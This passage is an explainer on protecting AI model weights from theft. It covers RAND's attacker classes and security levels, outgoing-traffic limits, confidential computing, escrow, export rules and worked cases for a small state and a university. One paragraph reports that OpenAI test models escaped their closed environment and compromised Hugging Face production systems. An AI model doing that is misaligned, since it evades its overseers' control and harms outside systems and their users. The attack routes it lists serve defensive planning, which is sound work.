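RAND puts insiders in class 3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. The grouping is awkward, since a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has a login.

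The budgets understate what states can do, because a state can reuse tools and stolen access from earlier operations. The most capable countries can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 operations. The risk to a developer therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants the developer's model.

### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

| Category | Routes | What attackers do | What helps |
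|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Use software flaws to run their own commands | Fast updates; little software near the weights |
| Stolen logins | 4 | Trick staff, guess passwords, find exposed keys | Physical security keys; minimal permissions |
| Broken access controls | 4 | Use flaws or hidden back doors in encryption and permission systems | Several independent layers of protection |
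| Ways around the controls | 3 | Find a wrong setting, a forgotten copy or an old login page | A register of all copies; regular checks of settings |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Attack machine-learning software, or copy the model through its answers | Reviewed software; limits on requests |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Tap cables, pick up signals from equipment, reach disconnected networks | Shielding; a ban on unapproved devices |
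| Physical access | 7 | Steal or tamper with equipment, by stealth or force | Guards, inspections, tamper-resistant hardware |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromise a product, code library or contractor | Vetted suppliers; a list of all software in use |
| People | 5 | Bribe, threaten or plant staff, or put pressure on the organisation | Background checks; two-person approval |

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that gave wider permissions than intended. Intruders got into the network of the American retailer Target through the company that serviced its heating and ventilation. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country. Encryption does little to protect data if an employee is forced at gunpoint to give access to it.

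RAND found real examples for most of the routes, but nearly all the examples involve data other than model weights. Its estimates of which attackers could use which routes are averages of the opinions of experts, who largely agreed about ordinary hacking but much less about spying and physical attacks. They judged eight of the routes feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

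### Five levels of security

Level 1 security stops amateurs but very little else. The developer relies mostly on protections that a good cloud provider and standard office software already offer. Staff have their own accounts with only the permissions they need, prove their identity in two ways, and install updates within about two weeks.

Level 2 requires good industry practice, applied without gaps. The developer keeps the weights on guarded servers and off laptops, encrypts them, logs every sensitive action and tracks all copies. Staff log in with physical security keys, outside specialists test the defences, and a qualified team is on call around the clock. These measures are not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at this level.

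At level 3, defenders assume that an attacker may already be inside. Even authorised researchers can use the weights only through software that returns answers or measurements without revealing them, or in a room whose computers have no outside connection. At least two people approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. An elite outside team tests the defences by trying to steal the weights with an employee's login. The developer also needs at least two dozen security staff, or 5% of its workforce if that is more. A laboratory with 40 employees can't meet these requirements alone, so it would have to store its weights with a larger organisation.

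Level 4 is meant to stop most state operations. Defenders build the most important rules into hardware because they no longer trust ordinary software to enforce them. The weights sit on isolated machines behind simple devices that limit what can leave. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted during use so that the machine's operator can't read them. Staff leave their phones outside, and the developer vets its investors. About 100 people work on security, at least ten of whom have experience of state-level attacks. The security team can veto a product that would endanger the weights.

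At level 5, the weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output the weights. Nobody works on the system alone, whatever their rank. There is no backup way in if a key is lost, because an attacker could use the backup too.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If each layer independently stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through 25%, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. In practice the layers are rarely so independent, since one administrator may hold the keys to several.

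### Why level 5 was out of reach

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Customers need to reach a commercial model over the internet, and no combination of standard products could protect a connected system against a determined, capable state. Such a state may know of dozens of flaws that the software's makers haven't found. An earlier RAND study found that outsiders typically took about five years to find a flaw that an attacker already knew about.

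Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist either. Organisations already keep small cryptographic keys in sealed devices that use a key without revealing it. An equivalent for weights would have to store hundreds of gigabytes, exchange data quickly with other devices, and give millions of answers without letting anyone reconstruct the weights from them. RAND knew of no such device. Confidential computing on AI processors was still immature and didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. Common machine-learning programs also relied on so many outside packages that they would probably fail a strict security review.

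Even with the right equipment, a developer would have to accept long outages, because staff couldn't connect a repair tool to the isolated network in an emergency. RAND expected that some measures would take years and require help from national security agencies.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents its lists as a guide for security teams, and implementing every measure on a list does not prove that a developer can stop the corresponding attacker.

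Outsiders can't easily tell how far developers have got since then, because developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its model Claude Opus 4, including two-person approval for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing traffic. The company aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. Judging only by the company's own description, that sounds roughly like level 3.

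A newer RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is only slightly more informative. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that most leading developers "might already" follow the practices of the lower levels. They expect levels 4 and 5 to require large changes in how companies work, and perhaps government support. This is an informed impression, not the result of an audit. A state that entrusts a developer with secret data, or a developer that entrusts its weights to a data centre, should ask for independent test results before assuming they are safe from foreign intelligence agencies.

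### Limits on outgoing traffic

The size of a large model helps its defenders, because a thief has to move a huge file without anyone noticing. A secret model the size of GLM-5.3 would have 744 billion weights, which take up 744 GB, or 5,952 gigabits, at one byte each. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, copying the whole file would take about 1 hour 39 minutes. On a Saturday night, the theft could be finished before anyone checks the alarms.

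If the servers can send out only 10 GB a day in total, the same theft takes

744 ÷ 10 ≈ 74 days.

The delay helps only if someone is monitoring for theft. Suppose the developer's monitoring has a 3% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. Over 74 days, the chance of detecting it is 1 − 0.97⁷⁴, or about 90%. The 3% is invented to illustrate how even mediocre monitoring has a good chance of catching a slow theft.

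Compression weakens this protection. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 is 217 GB, so a thief could copy it out in 22 days, and the chance of catching them would fall to about 49%. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. RAND recommends setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, partly because even some of the weights might be useful to a thief.

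A limit of 10 GB a day would allow almost five complete copies of the weights to be taken out each year. RAND suggests much stricter limits. At level 3, it suggests that researchers who run their own programs on the weights should be limited to taking out less than 1% of the file's size per year. At level 4, a hardware limit covers all connections together, and RAND's example is 5% a year. For this model, that would be 37 GB a year, or about 100 MB a day.

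A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 100 MB is roughly 25 million tokens. In the earlier cost example, a firm with 50 employees generated five million tokens a day, so a protected copy under the level 4 limit could serve about five such firms. This might be enough for a ministry, but a public service with millions of users would need a looser limit or a very large number of separately protected copies. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

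Traffic limits also leave several gaps:

- An employee can carry the weights out on a portable drive, or a thief can find a backup on a machine without a limit.
- The developer has to exempt its own transfers to new data centres. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each one.
- Small models leave quickly. A model with five billion weights takes up 5 GB at one byte each, so it would be gone in half a day under the 10 GB limit.
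- Passwords, encryption keys and descriptions of training methods are tiny by comparison.
- An intruder who can send requests to the model can misuse it where it is, without taking the weights at all.

### Leaks by recipients and thefts by intruders

The best-known losses of language-model weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, its first Llama model, to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the files where anyone could download them. In January 2024 a compressed version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

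Better network security at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented these leaks, because the developers had given the files to recipients on purpose. They could have approved fewer people, hosted the model instead, or marked each copy to make leaks traceable, which may deter a careless recipient. RAND's level 4 measures forbid giving third parties access to the weights, so a developer that wants this level of protection has to host the model or send a protected copy instead of offering gated downloads.

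As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights by outside intruders. Nothing suggests that the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 obtained its weights.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment and, in July 2026, compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, using tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Many developers store their models on Hugging Face, including private ones, so such an intrusion could put unpublished weights at risk, though the break-in alone does not confirm that any were stolen.

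Some thefts may have gone unreported. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies may also choose not to disclose break-ins. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes a reported break-in at an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023 but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government.

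### Why secure weights don't secure the methods

The intruder in OpenAI's forum is not believed to have reached any training data or algorithms, but staff discussions can reveal how a company builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge "algorithmic insights", which include ways to design and train a model, improve it after training, and run it faster or more cheaply.

A developer can lock its weights in a few places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Many engineers need to know a method to use it, and some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a few sentences. Even under the 10 GB daily limit, a page of notes could be sent out in a fraction of a second, and an employee could memorize the contents and take them out without using the network.

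The 2026 report lists 44 routes by which attackers could obtain a company's methods, in the same nine categories as before. Six apply only to methods. Attackers can question former employees, draw current ones into revealing conversations, watch or listen from outside the building, do the same from inside, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. They can also tamper with training data so that a model later gives away what it has learned about the company's work. The study's 20 experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much at conferences or parties without meaning harm.

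The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people understand a whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that this becomes burdensome at the higher levels, where a developer might have to restrict travel, remote work and communication between researchers. Engineers who can't discuss their work with colleagues will probably solve problems more slowly. A developer may therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

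Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. Stolen methods can help build several generations of models, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of

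2^(24/8) = 8.

A thief would save less than that, because researchers publish many of their methods and competitors discover others independently.

Keeping training methods secret requires protecting the weights, because an expert can work out some of a model's design from them. A ministry or institute that receives only a protected copy doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, so keeping those methods secret is mostly the developer's task.

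### Legal duties to protect weights

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They then choose measures suited to those attackers, such as encrypting the weights, limiting who can reach them, screening staff and having outsiders test the defences.

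The code doesn't require developers to reach a particular RAND level, though the attackers it names resemble RAND's class 3. Its security commitment ends when a developer publishes the weights, and it exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. This exemption follows the marginal-risk argument, but it means each strong open release can reduce the number of closed models that developers must protect under the code.

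California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest security plans could comply by describing them honestly and carrying them out.

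Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign agency could copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft under this rule. Only companies that have trained very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. A small institute that keeps a protected copy of someone else's model would not normally have to meet the Californian or European requirements, so the developer has to write the security duties into its contract with the institute.

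## Keeping protected weights in a recipient's country or laboratory

Some recipients need a better model than any they can download, but can't use one hosted elsewhere because their data has to stay in their country or laboratory. A developer can serve them in four ways that give up less control than publishing the weights. It can run a data centre in their country, place a sealed machine in their building, license a copy of the weights to them, or leave a copy in escrow with a third party, who releases it if the service stops.

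### Local data centres, sealed machines, licensed copies and escrow

OpenAI chose the United Arab Emirates for the first data centre in its programme for partner countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due to start in 2026. OpenAI says that nobody can reach its models or systems at such sites without its direct approval, and that it assesses the risk of each new model before deployment because some models may not suit some sites. The host country can use models running on nearby machines but does not receive its own copy of them.

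On 2 December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude models in their own data centres. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), the customer supplies space and electricity, while AWS supplies and runs the chips, networks and storage. Wheatley writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) that the Turkish bank Akbank already uses the service, but Infobae lists the bank among organisations that want to use it. The Brazilian state oil company Petrobras says only that it is exploring the idea.

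Google offers a server that lets customers send requests to its Gemini model but not read the model's weights. Google Cloud's documentation describes a single Dell machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors, which the customer buys and a Google technician sets up. Its power supplies deliver at most 16.8 kilowatts. A ministry that needs one or two of these servers therefore doesn't need a project on the scale of the one in Abu Dhabi, where the first 200 megawatts could power almost 12,000 of them, not counting cooling.

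This version of Google's machine requires a constant internet connection. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) also describes a fully disconnected version on hardware that Google supplies. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells a disconnected version too. Its chief executive claims in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model is held only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and that tampering disables the machine until somebody returns it. He sees a market in smaller countries where Google has no data centre. A clinic with an unreliable electricity supply should ask how a disconnected machine reloads its model after a power cut.

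Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini under a per-server licence, but the customer doesn't get readable weights. With a true licensed copy, the recipient gets readable weights and promises to protect them. The developer of the SAGE Celer models offers the two larger ones this way to organisations that pass a review. A contract can limit the number of copies, allow inspections and require deletion at the end, but a developer can't verify that the recipient has deleted every copy. Penalties also deter only a recipient that can pay them. If a firm worth $2 million leaks a model that cost $100 million to train, the developer can recover at most 2% of the training cost from it.

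Escrow addresses the fear that access will be cut off. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that France's President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June 2026 of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. No public example of escrow for a leading model in 2025 or 2026 has come to light, though private contracts may include it.

An escrow arrangement could work by storing an encrypted copy on the recipient's machine in advance and giving only the key *k* to outsiders. To avoid relying on one of them, the developer can divide the key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. It picks random numbers *a* and *b* and gives holder number *i* the value

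*f*(*i*) = *k* + *ai* + *bi*².

Anyone with three of these values can work out the whole curve, including *k*. Someone with only two learns nothing about *k*, provided the developer does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. If each holder independently had a 90% chance of responding in a crisis, at least three would respond about 99% of the time.

The holders should live under different governments, since a single government could otherwise forbid them all to act. The contract has to define which events count as a cut-off, because a developer may have a good reason to suspend a customer that misuses the model. The recipient needs the hardware ready beforehand and the right to keep using a model that will receive no more corrections.

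| Arrangement | Who runs the machine | Who can read the weights | Who can stop the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in the country | Developer or cloud company | Developer, unless the hardware prevents it | Developer, cloud company, either government | Stargate UAE; Claude on AWS equipment |
| Sealed machine | Recipient or a reseller | Nobody on the premises, if the seal holds | Developer, if the machine needs its approval; whoever controls the power | Gemini on a Google-certified server |
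| Licensed copy | Recipient | Recipient | Nobody reliably | Larger SAGE Celer models |
| Escrow | Recipient, after release | Recipient, unless the machine is also sealed | Nobody reliably, after release | None known |

### How confidential computing works

A processor has to work with decrypted weights. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security firm and the developer, considers them too immature for large AI models. Confidential computing instead confines the decrypted weights to a part of the machine that its operator can't read. It works in five steps:

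1. The developer encrypts the weights with a key *k* and sends the file to the recipient. Without *k* the file is useless, so the recipient can store it on ordinary disks.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a short number *m* from the software it loads. Changing a single byte of that software gives a different *m*. The hardware signs *m* with a secret key that ultimately depends on the chip's manufacturer, and the AI processors produce a signed report of their own. Engineers call this attestation.
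3. A key server checks the signatures and compares *m* with a list of approved values. If everything matches, it sends *k* over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.
4. The protected environment decrypts the weights and answers requests. The hardware encrypts the main memory and the traffic between processors.
5. To withdraw the model, the developer tells the key server to stop approving the machine.

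The last step has no effect on a key that the machine already holds, unless the software regularly requests approval and stops when it gets none. Google's connected machine, for example, shuts the model down if it loses contact with Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes. If the operator deleted that rule, the altered software would produce a different *m* and the key server would not release the key. A disconnected machine can't request approval, so the model's developer would have to rely on an expiry date in the software or on getting the machine back.

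Large models need several processors, so the links between them need protection as well. The 2025 guide excludes these links, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that encrypts them. The loss of speed can be small. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

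According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design prevents an administrator from reading the weights from memory, a thief from using the file on the disk, and ordinary debugging tools from working on the protected software. It doesn't cover physical attacks, information leaks through, for example, timing or power use, or a dishonest person in charge of the key server. Faults in the protected software can also expose the weights. The operator can still switch the machine off or block its network.

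Developers also have to protect the weights before and after use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat all the other protections. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends protection from when a request enters the system until the answer reaches its recipient.

Recipients take a risk too, because the developer's software runs where they can't inspect it. NVIDIA lists a malicious software image from the developer among the dangers that confidential computing doesn't address. A ministry should limit which outside addresses the machine can contact, and ask for an independent review of the software before it is approved.

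The same privacy makes misuse harder to investigate. AWS says that neither its staff nor Anthropic's can see what customers ask Claude on their own premises. The developer can put filters inside the protected environment, where the recipient can't remove them without changing *m*, but it can't read a suspicious conversation. Encryption also doesn't prevent distillation.

### The owner of the building

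A sealed machine is hardest to defend against whoever owns the building it is in. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, confidential hardware was designed to stop attacks through software, such as those by an administrator with full control of the operating system. Attestation shows which software is running but not who has physical access to the machine, so a developer has to assess its physical surroundings separately.

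A recipient that owns the machine holding the weights has more opportunity to extract them than a burglar, who may have only one night and has to get past the guards. The owner employs the guards, can keep the machine for months, can practise on identical hardware bought elsewhere, and can explain a suspicious interruption as a power cut. Researchers with physical access to confidential computing hardware have defeated its protections.

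Pattern Labs and Anthropic, following RAND, require protection against physical attacks at security levels 4 and 5. A sealed machine in an ordinary server room therefore doesn't reach level 4, however strong its encryption, but it makes theft much harder for a remote intruder or an employee who has only a login.

The developer can post its own guards, attach seals that show tampering and inspect the room without notice. These measures deter an owner who wants the relationship to continue but won't stop one who has decided to steal the model. It is safer to keep the most dangerous models off machines that the developer doesn't guard. The models that AWS offers on customers' premises include Fable but not the restricted Mythos 5. Wheatley says Fable is available only in some regions.

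### What a ministry, a university and a small firm can protect

Even leading developers have struggled to reach the higher security levels. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, said in the talk *Security* that, by her own estimate, most were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3. They have had over a year to improve since then, but ordinary recipients have far fewer specialists and are unlikely to do better.

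A twenty-person firm can manage level 1. For level 2, covering even one round-the-clock post would take five people, a quarter of the firm. Level 3 would require more security staff than the firm has employees.

A university department is also likely to reach only level 1, because students and visitors come and go and researchers install their own software. The university's central computing service might reach level 2 in one locked room. Level 3 would require background checks and strict limits on who may handle the weights, which many universities would find hard to combine with open recruitment.

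A ministry in a well-organised state could plausibly reach level 2 with help from its national cyber-security agency. It might reach level 3 by putting the machine in an existing military or intelligence facility, if the agency running it has enough staff. A ministry with two security officials is closer to level 1. None of these recipients could meet level 4 alone, since RAND expects about 100 people to work on security at that level. These are judgements based on RAND's requirements, and an individual recipient could do better or worse.

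Shared hosting lets several recipients use one well-protected site. If six small states each built a level 3 site, they would need at least 144 security staff in total, compared with 24 for one shared site. The money they save could pay for guards and regular tests by outsiders. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) reports that an AWS customer can share its capacity with partners it trusts, such as agencies in a national AI programme. Cirrascale doesn't share its machines between customers, so a group of ministries would have to buy as a single customer.

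A national site gives ministries, hospitals and universities much stronger security without moving their data abroad. A regional site spreads the cost further, but five of the six states then depend on the sixth, and some may have laws that forbid sending patient records there. The states also need to agree who gets priority when all the processors are in use during an emergency. For a twenty-person firm, either kind of site is effectively hosted access with a nearer host, which is probably what it needs.

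### How risk grows with the number of copies

Suppose each of *n* sites has an independent chance *p* of losing the weights to a thief in a given year. The chance that all of them avoid theft is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 2%, twenty sites give

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The 2% yearly risk per site is illustrative, because too few thefts have been recorded to measure it. At 2%, the chance of at least one theft across all twenty sites rises to about 87% over five years. Keeping the combined yearly risk at 2% would require a risk of only about 0.1% at each site.

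One careless recipient can account for much of the total risk of theft. If nineteen sites each have a 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one theft is about 9%. Adding a single site with a 10% risk doubles that chance to 18%. A developer therefore reduces the total risk more by improving or removing its weakest site than by perfecting the others.

By this formula, shared hosting is safer even if one large site attracts more attackers. With these figures, a regional site would be more likely to lose the weights than twenty separate ones only if its yearly risk exceeded 33%. But a failure at the shared site would interrupt everyone's service, so the states may want a second site, which would mean protecting another copy of the weights.

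The sites aren't really independent if they use the same software, because one flaw may open them all. Let *c* be the yearly chance that thieves exploit a shared flaw, and *q* each site's separate chance of theft for other reasons. The chance of at least one theft becomes

1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *c* is 1% and each site's total risk stays at 2%, *q* is also about 1%. The chance of at least one theft across twenty sites then falls from 33% to 19%, because thefts tend to happen at several sites at once instead of in different years.

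That isn't a reason to prefer shared software, because a tool that opens twenty sites is more useful to an attacker than a tool that opens one. Attackers will therefore try harder to find the flaw, which may raise every site's risk above 2%. A shared flaw also endangers all the recipients' own data at once. However, the developer can repair one common system faster than twenty different ones. It should keep a common system but give each site separate keys and administrators, and install updates at a few sites before the rest.

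### Pressure from governments

A host state can obtain weights without stealing them if its courts can order somebody to hand them over. Police can also seize a machine, parliament can pass a law that overrides a contract, and officials can threaten local staff. How likely this is depends on the country, so a developer should take local legal advice before sending anything.

A developer can prepare for a state order to hand over readable weights by ensuring that nobody in the country can release the key. Local employees then can't comply, though they may still suffer for not complying. If the state seizes a sealed machine, it gets the hardware and encrypted files, and has unlimited time to attack them. The developer can cut off approval as soon as it learns of the seizure, but this doesn't erase anything the state has already extracted.

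Diplomatic agreements may help protect the weights. Estonia keeps backup copies of government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects the site from search, much like an embassy. A host state could promise something similar for a developer's machines. The promise would be more credible if the state would lose the service by breaking it, but a later government could still decide that the weights were worth more than the service.

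The recipient also faces pressure from the developer's government. If the US government ordered Google to stop serving a country, the connected machine there would shut down soon after Google stopped approving it. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, surveyed "sovereign" products from companies including Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they often change how a country depends on these companies without ending that dependence. A sealed machine may be enough for a ministry that wants to keep its data at home, but a ministry that wants to survive a foreign cut-off needs a disconnected version, and even then may lose updates and repairs.

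### US rules on exporting weights

The general US control on exporting model weights, issued in January 2025, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations and exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the largest published one, so each larger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The Commerce Department believed that no existing model yet met the conditions for control.

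Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary, lists 18 destinations for which the US Commerce Department expected to approve applications. The list includes Ireland and New Zealand but no African, Latin American or Southeast Asian country, and it omits some European Union members, including Estonia and Portugal. By default, the department would have refused applications for most smaller states.

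The control had little practical effect. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule. After a decision by Congress's audit office, Pillsbury, another law firm, warned that the rule was still legally in effect. The November 2026 rule ended that uncertainty by removing the control.

Developers don't need a licence under that control today, but the government has shown that it can restrict a single company's models by letter. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic relied on a law about emerging technologies and on rules against military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented because the department treated access to a model as an export. The department's published advice since 2009 had been that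 remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court.

The directive also covered transfers within a country, so placing weights abroad in advance would not necessarily protect a recipient from a similar order. A developer should explain in its contract what happens to a local copy if such an order is issued, including whether the recipient may keep using it during a legal dispute over the order.

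Hardware rules now matter more than weight rules for many local arrangements. The November rule exempts American companies from the new chip licences in countries such as Indonesia, which favours sites run by those companies over state-run sites. Holland & Knight explains that in the United Arab Emirates the exception covers only transactions between entities that the US government has approved in advance.

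Regional hosts also have to know who their customers are. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies from China or other restricted countries. An H200 processor counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 processors. A host with a few eight-processor servers can't reach it. But Katten's list of restricted countries also includes Cambodia, Haiti and Nicaragua, so a large regional centre might have to count use by companies from some of the small states it wants to serve. If a host can't give its supplier adequate information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A shared site therefore needs good customer records before it orders chips.

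## Three worked decisions and the risk each leaves

A state of three million people, a university institute and a twenty-person firm need quite different arrangements. These three examples are invented, so their figures are assumptions, but a real case offers lessons for each.

### A state of three million people

The hypothetical state has a national emergency team of 12 security analysts, about 10,000 officials who work with documents, and a government data centre at roughly RAND's security level 2. Its law lets most paperwork go abroad but keeps tax and health records in the country. It is on good terms with the United States but has no agreement guaranteeing access to American models.

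The analysts want to find flaws in government software before attackers do. The officials want help with letters, translations and questions from the public. The state should first decide which services matter most, because 12 people can't check everything. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), an Estonian defence doctrine, calls these services the "minimum viable state". For the invented state, they might include the population register, benefit payments, hospital records, electricity and emergency calls. The doctrine says that attackers now sometimes exploit a flaw within hours of its publication, and it aims to keep attacks from being decisive rather than to prevent them all.

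An ordinary hosted model would refuse some of the analysts' work, and AWS doesn't offer Mythos 5 on customers' premises. GLM-5.3 could do much of the work but trails the newest closed models. Trusted access is therefore the best choice for the analysts, with GLM-5.3 as a backup.

Iceland, with about 400,000 people, has a similar arrangement. On 4 November, the government announced that its IT service centre and its national response team, CERT-IS, had received a specialised OpenAI model through the company's government programme (Teige, *Iceland Brings AI Into Cyber Defense*, 2026). Three weeks later, an attack on Reykjavik's systems led the city to disconnect many of its online services. DV's *Viðbragðsáætlun almannavarna virkjuð vegna tíðra netárása með gervigreind* (2026) reports that the authorities also activated the national emergency plan for critical information systems, because attackers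 in Iceland and neighbouring countries were using AI more. DV doesn't say whether the attackers in Reykjavik used AI.

The attack is not evidence that trusted access fails, because three weeks is too short to repair much, and the access went to two national agencies while the damaged systems belonged to a city. It is a good reason for the invented state to include its cities from the start. The state should designate their systems as protected infrastructure before it applies, so that OpenAI's government terms cover them.

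OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives some idea of what the analysts could achieve, though the company is describing its own product. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik issued fixes. Two EU security bodies reviewed 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed.

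If nearly every report is genuine, the team will have to act on nearly all of them. Suppose the 12 analysts can spend half their time on the model's findings, and each finding takes three working days to confirm, repair and install. They can then handle ten a week. If the model produces 20 a week, 260 flaws will be unrepaired after half a year, and a list of them would be very useful to an attacker. The team should scan no faster than it can repair, begin with the essential services, and keep the list on a machine with no internet connection.

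The state should apply to two providers at once, because admission can be slow. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that the EU would have access, and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. Project Glasswing was extended to 15 more countries, and Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* names 12 of them, mostly from press reports. The smallest of the 12 is Switzerland, with about nine million people.

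Estonia's school programme is a more useful precedent for the officials' paperwork. Its agreement with OpenAI keeps pupils' data under Estonian control and bars the company from training its general models on them, as tportal reports in *Dok se drugi bave zabranama i ograničenjima AI-ja, Estonija kreće u suprotnom smjeru*. That agreement ends in February 2027. ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* describes the tender for its replacement, which is to provide at least 30,000 accounts from March 2027 to August 2028. The new provider may not train on user data either, and schools may not read pupils' conversations.

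At the maximum price of €2 million before tax, 30,000 accounts would cost €3.70 each per month. But only about one in six pupils with a licence uses the current platform each week. If that doesn't change, each active user would cost about €22 a month. Some pupils told reporters that they prefer ordinary ChatGPT because it just answers the question. The invented state should therefore start with a few hundred officials and buy more accounts only if they use them. It should also let the old and new contracts overlap, since Estonia's dates leave little time for a late decision.

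The state has trusted access for the analysts, two ordinary hosted models for paperwork that may go abroad, and two servers running GLM-5.3 in its own data centre. One server handles tax and health documents every day. The other is a reserve for the analysts, who use it one day a month to make sure it still works. At the H100 price used earlier, the 16 processors would cost $400,000, or about 13 cents per resident, not counting the rest of the equipment and the staff.

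Analysts may use the restricted model only from the team's own machines, with physical security keys, and only on systems named in advance. The state should reconsider the arrangement if:

- repairs to an essential service typically take longer than 30 days;
- the logs show work on a system that isn't on the list;
- the state waits over three months for a version that other governments already have;
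- an essential office falls behind when the state switches off its hosted models for a day, as it should do twice a year.

Residents bear most of the remaining risk. Old hospital software may stay unrepaired, and if access to the hosted model is cut off, the reserve model may miss flaws that the hosted one would have found. If an analyst lends out a login and someone misuses it, the victims bear the harm first, and the state may have to compensate them, depending on its law and contract.

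### A university institute that studies model internals

Assume the institute has 15 researchers, a third of them visitors, and enough money to rent a few processors. It handles no personal data. Its researchers want to know how language models in general store facts and make plans, so they don't need any particular company's product.

Open weights are the simplest form of access that would let the researchers work on a network's internal values. Ordinary hosted access and a sealed machine would not allow this. A closed developer could offer supervised sessions, but the researchers would have to wait for staff to check their results.

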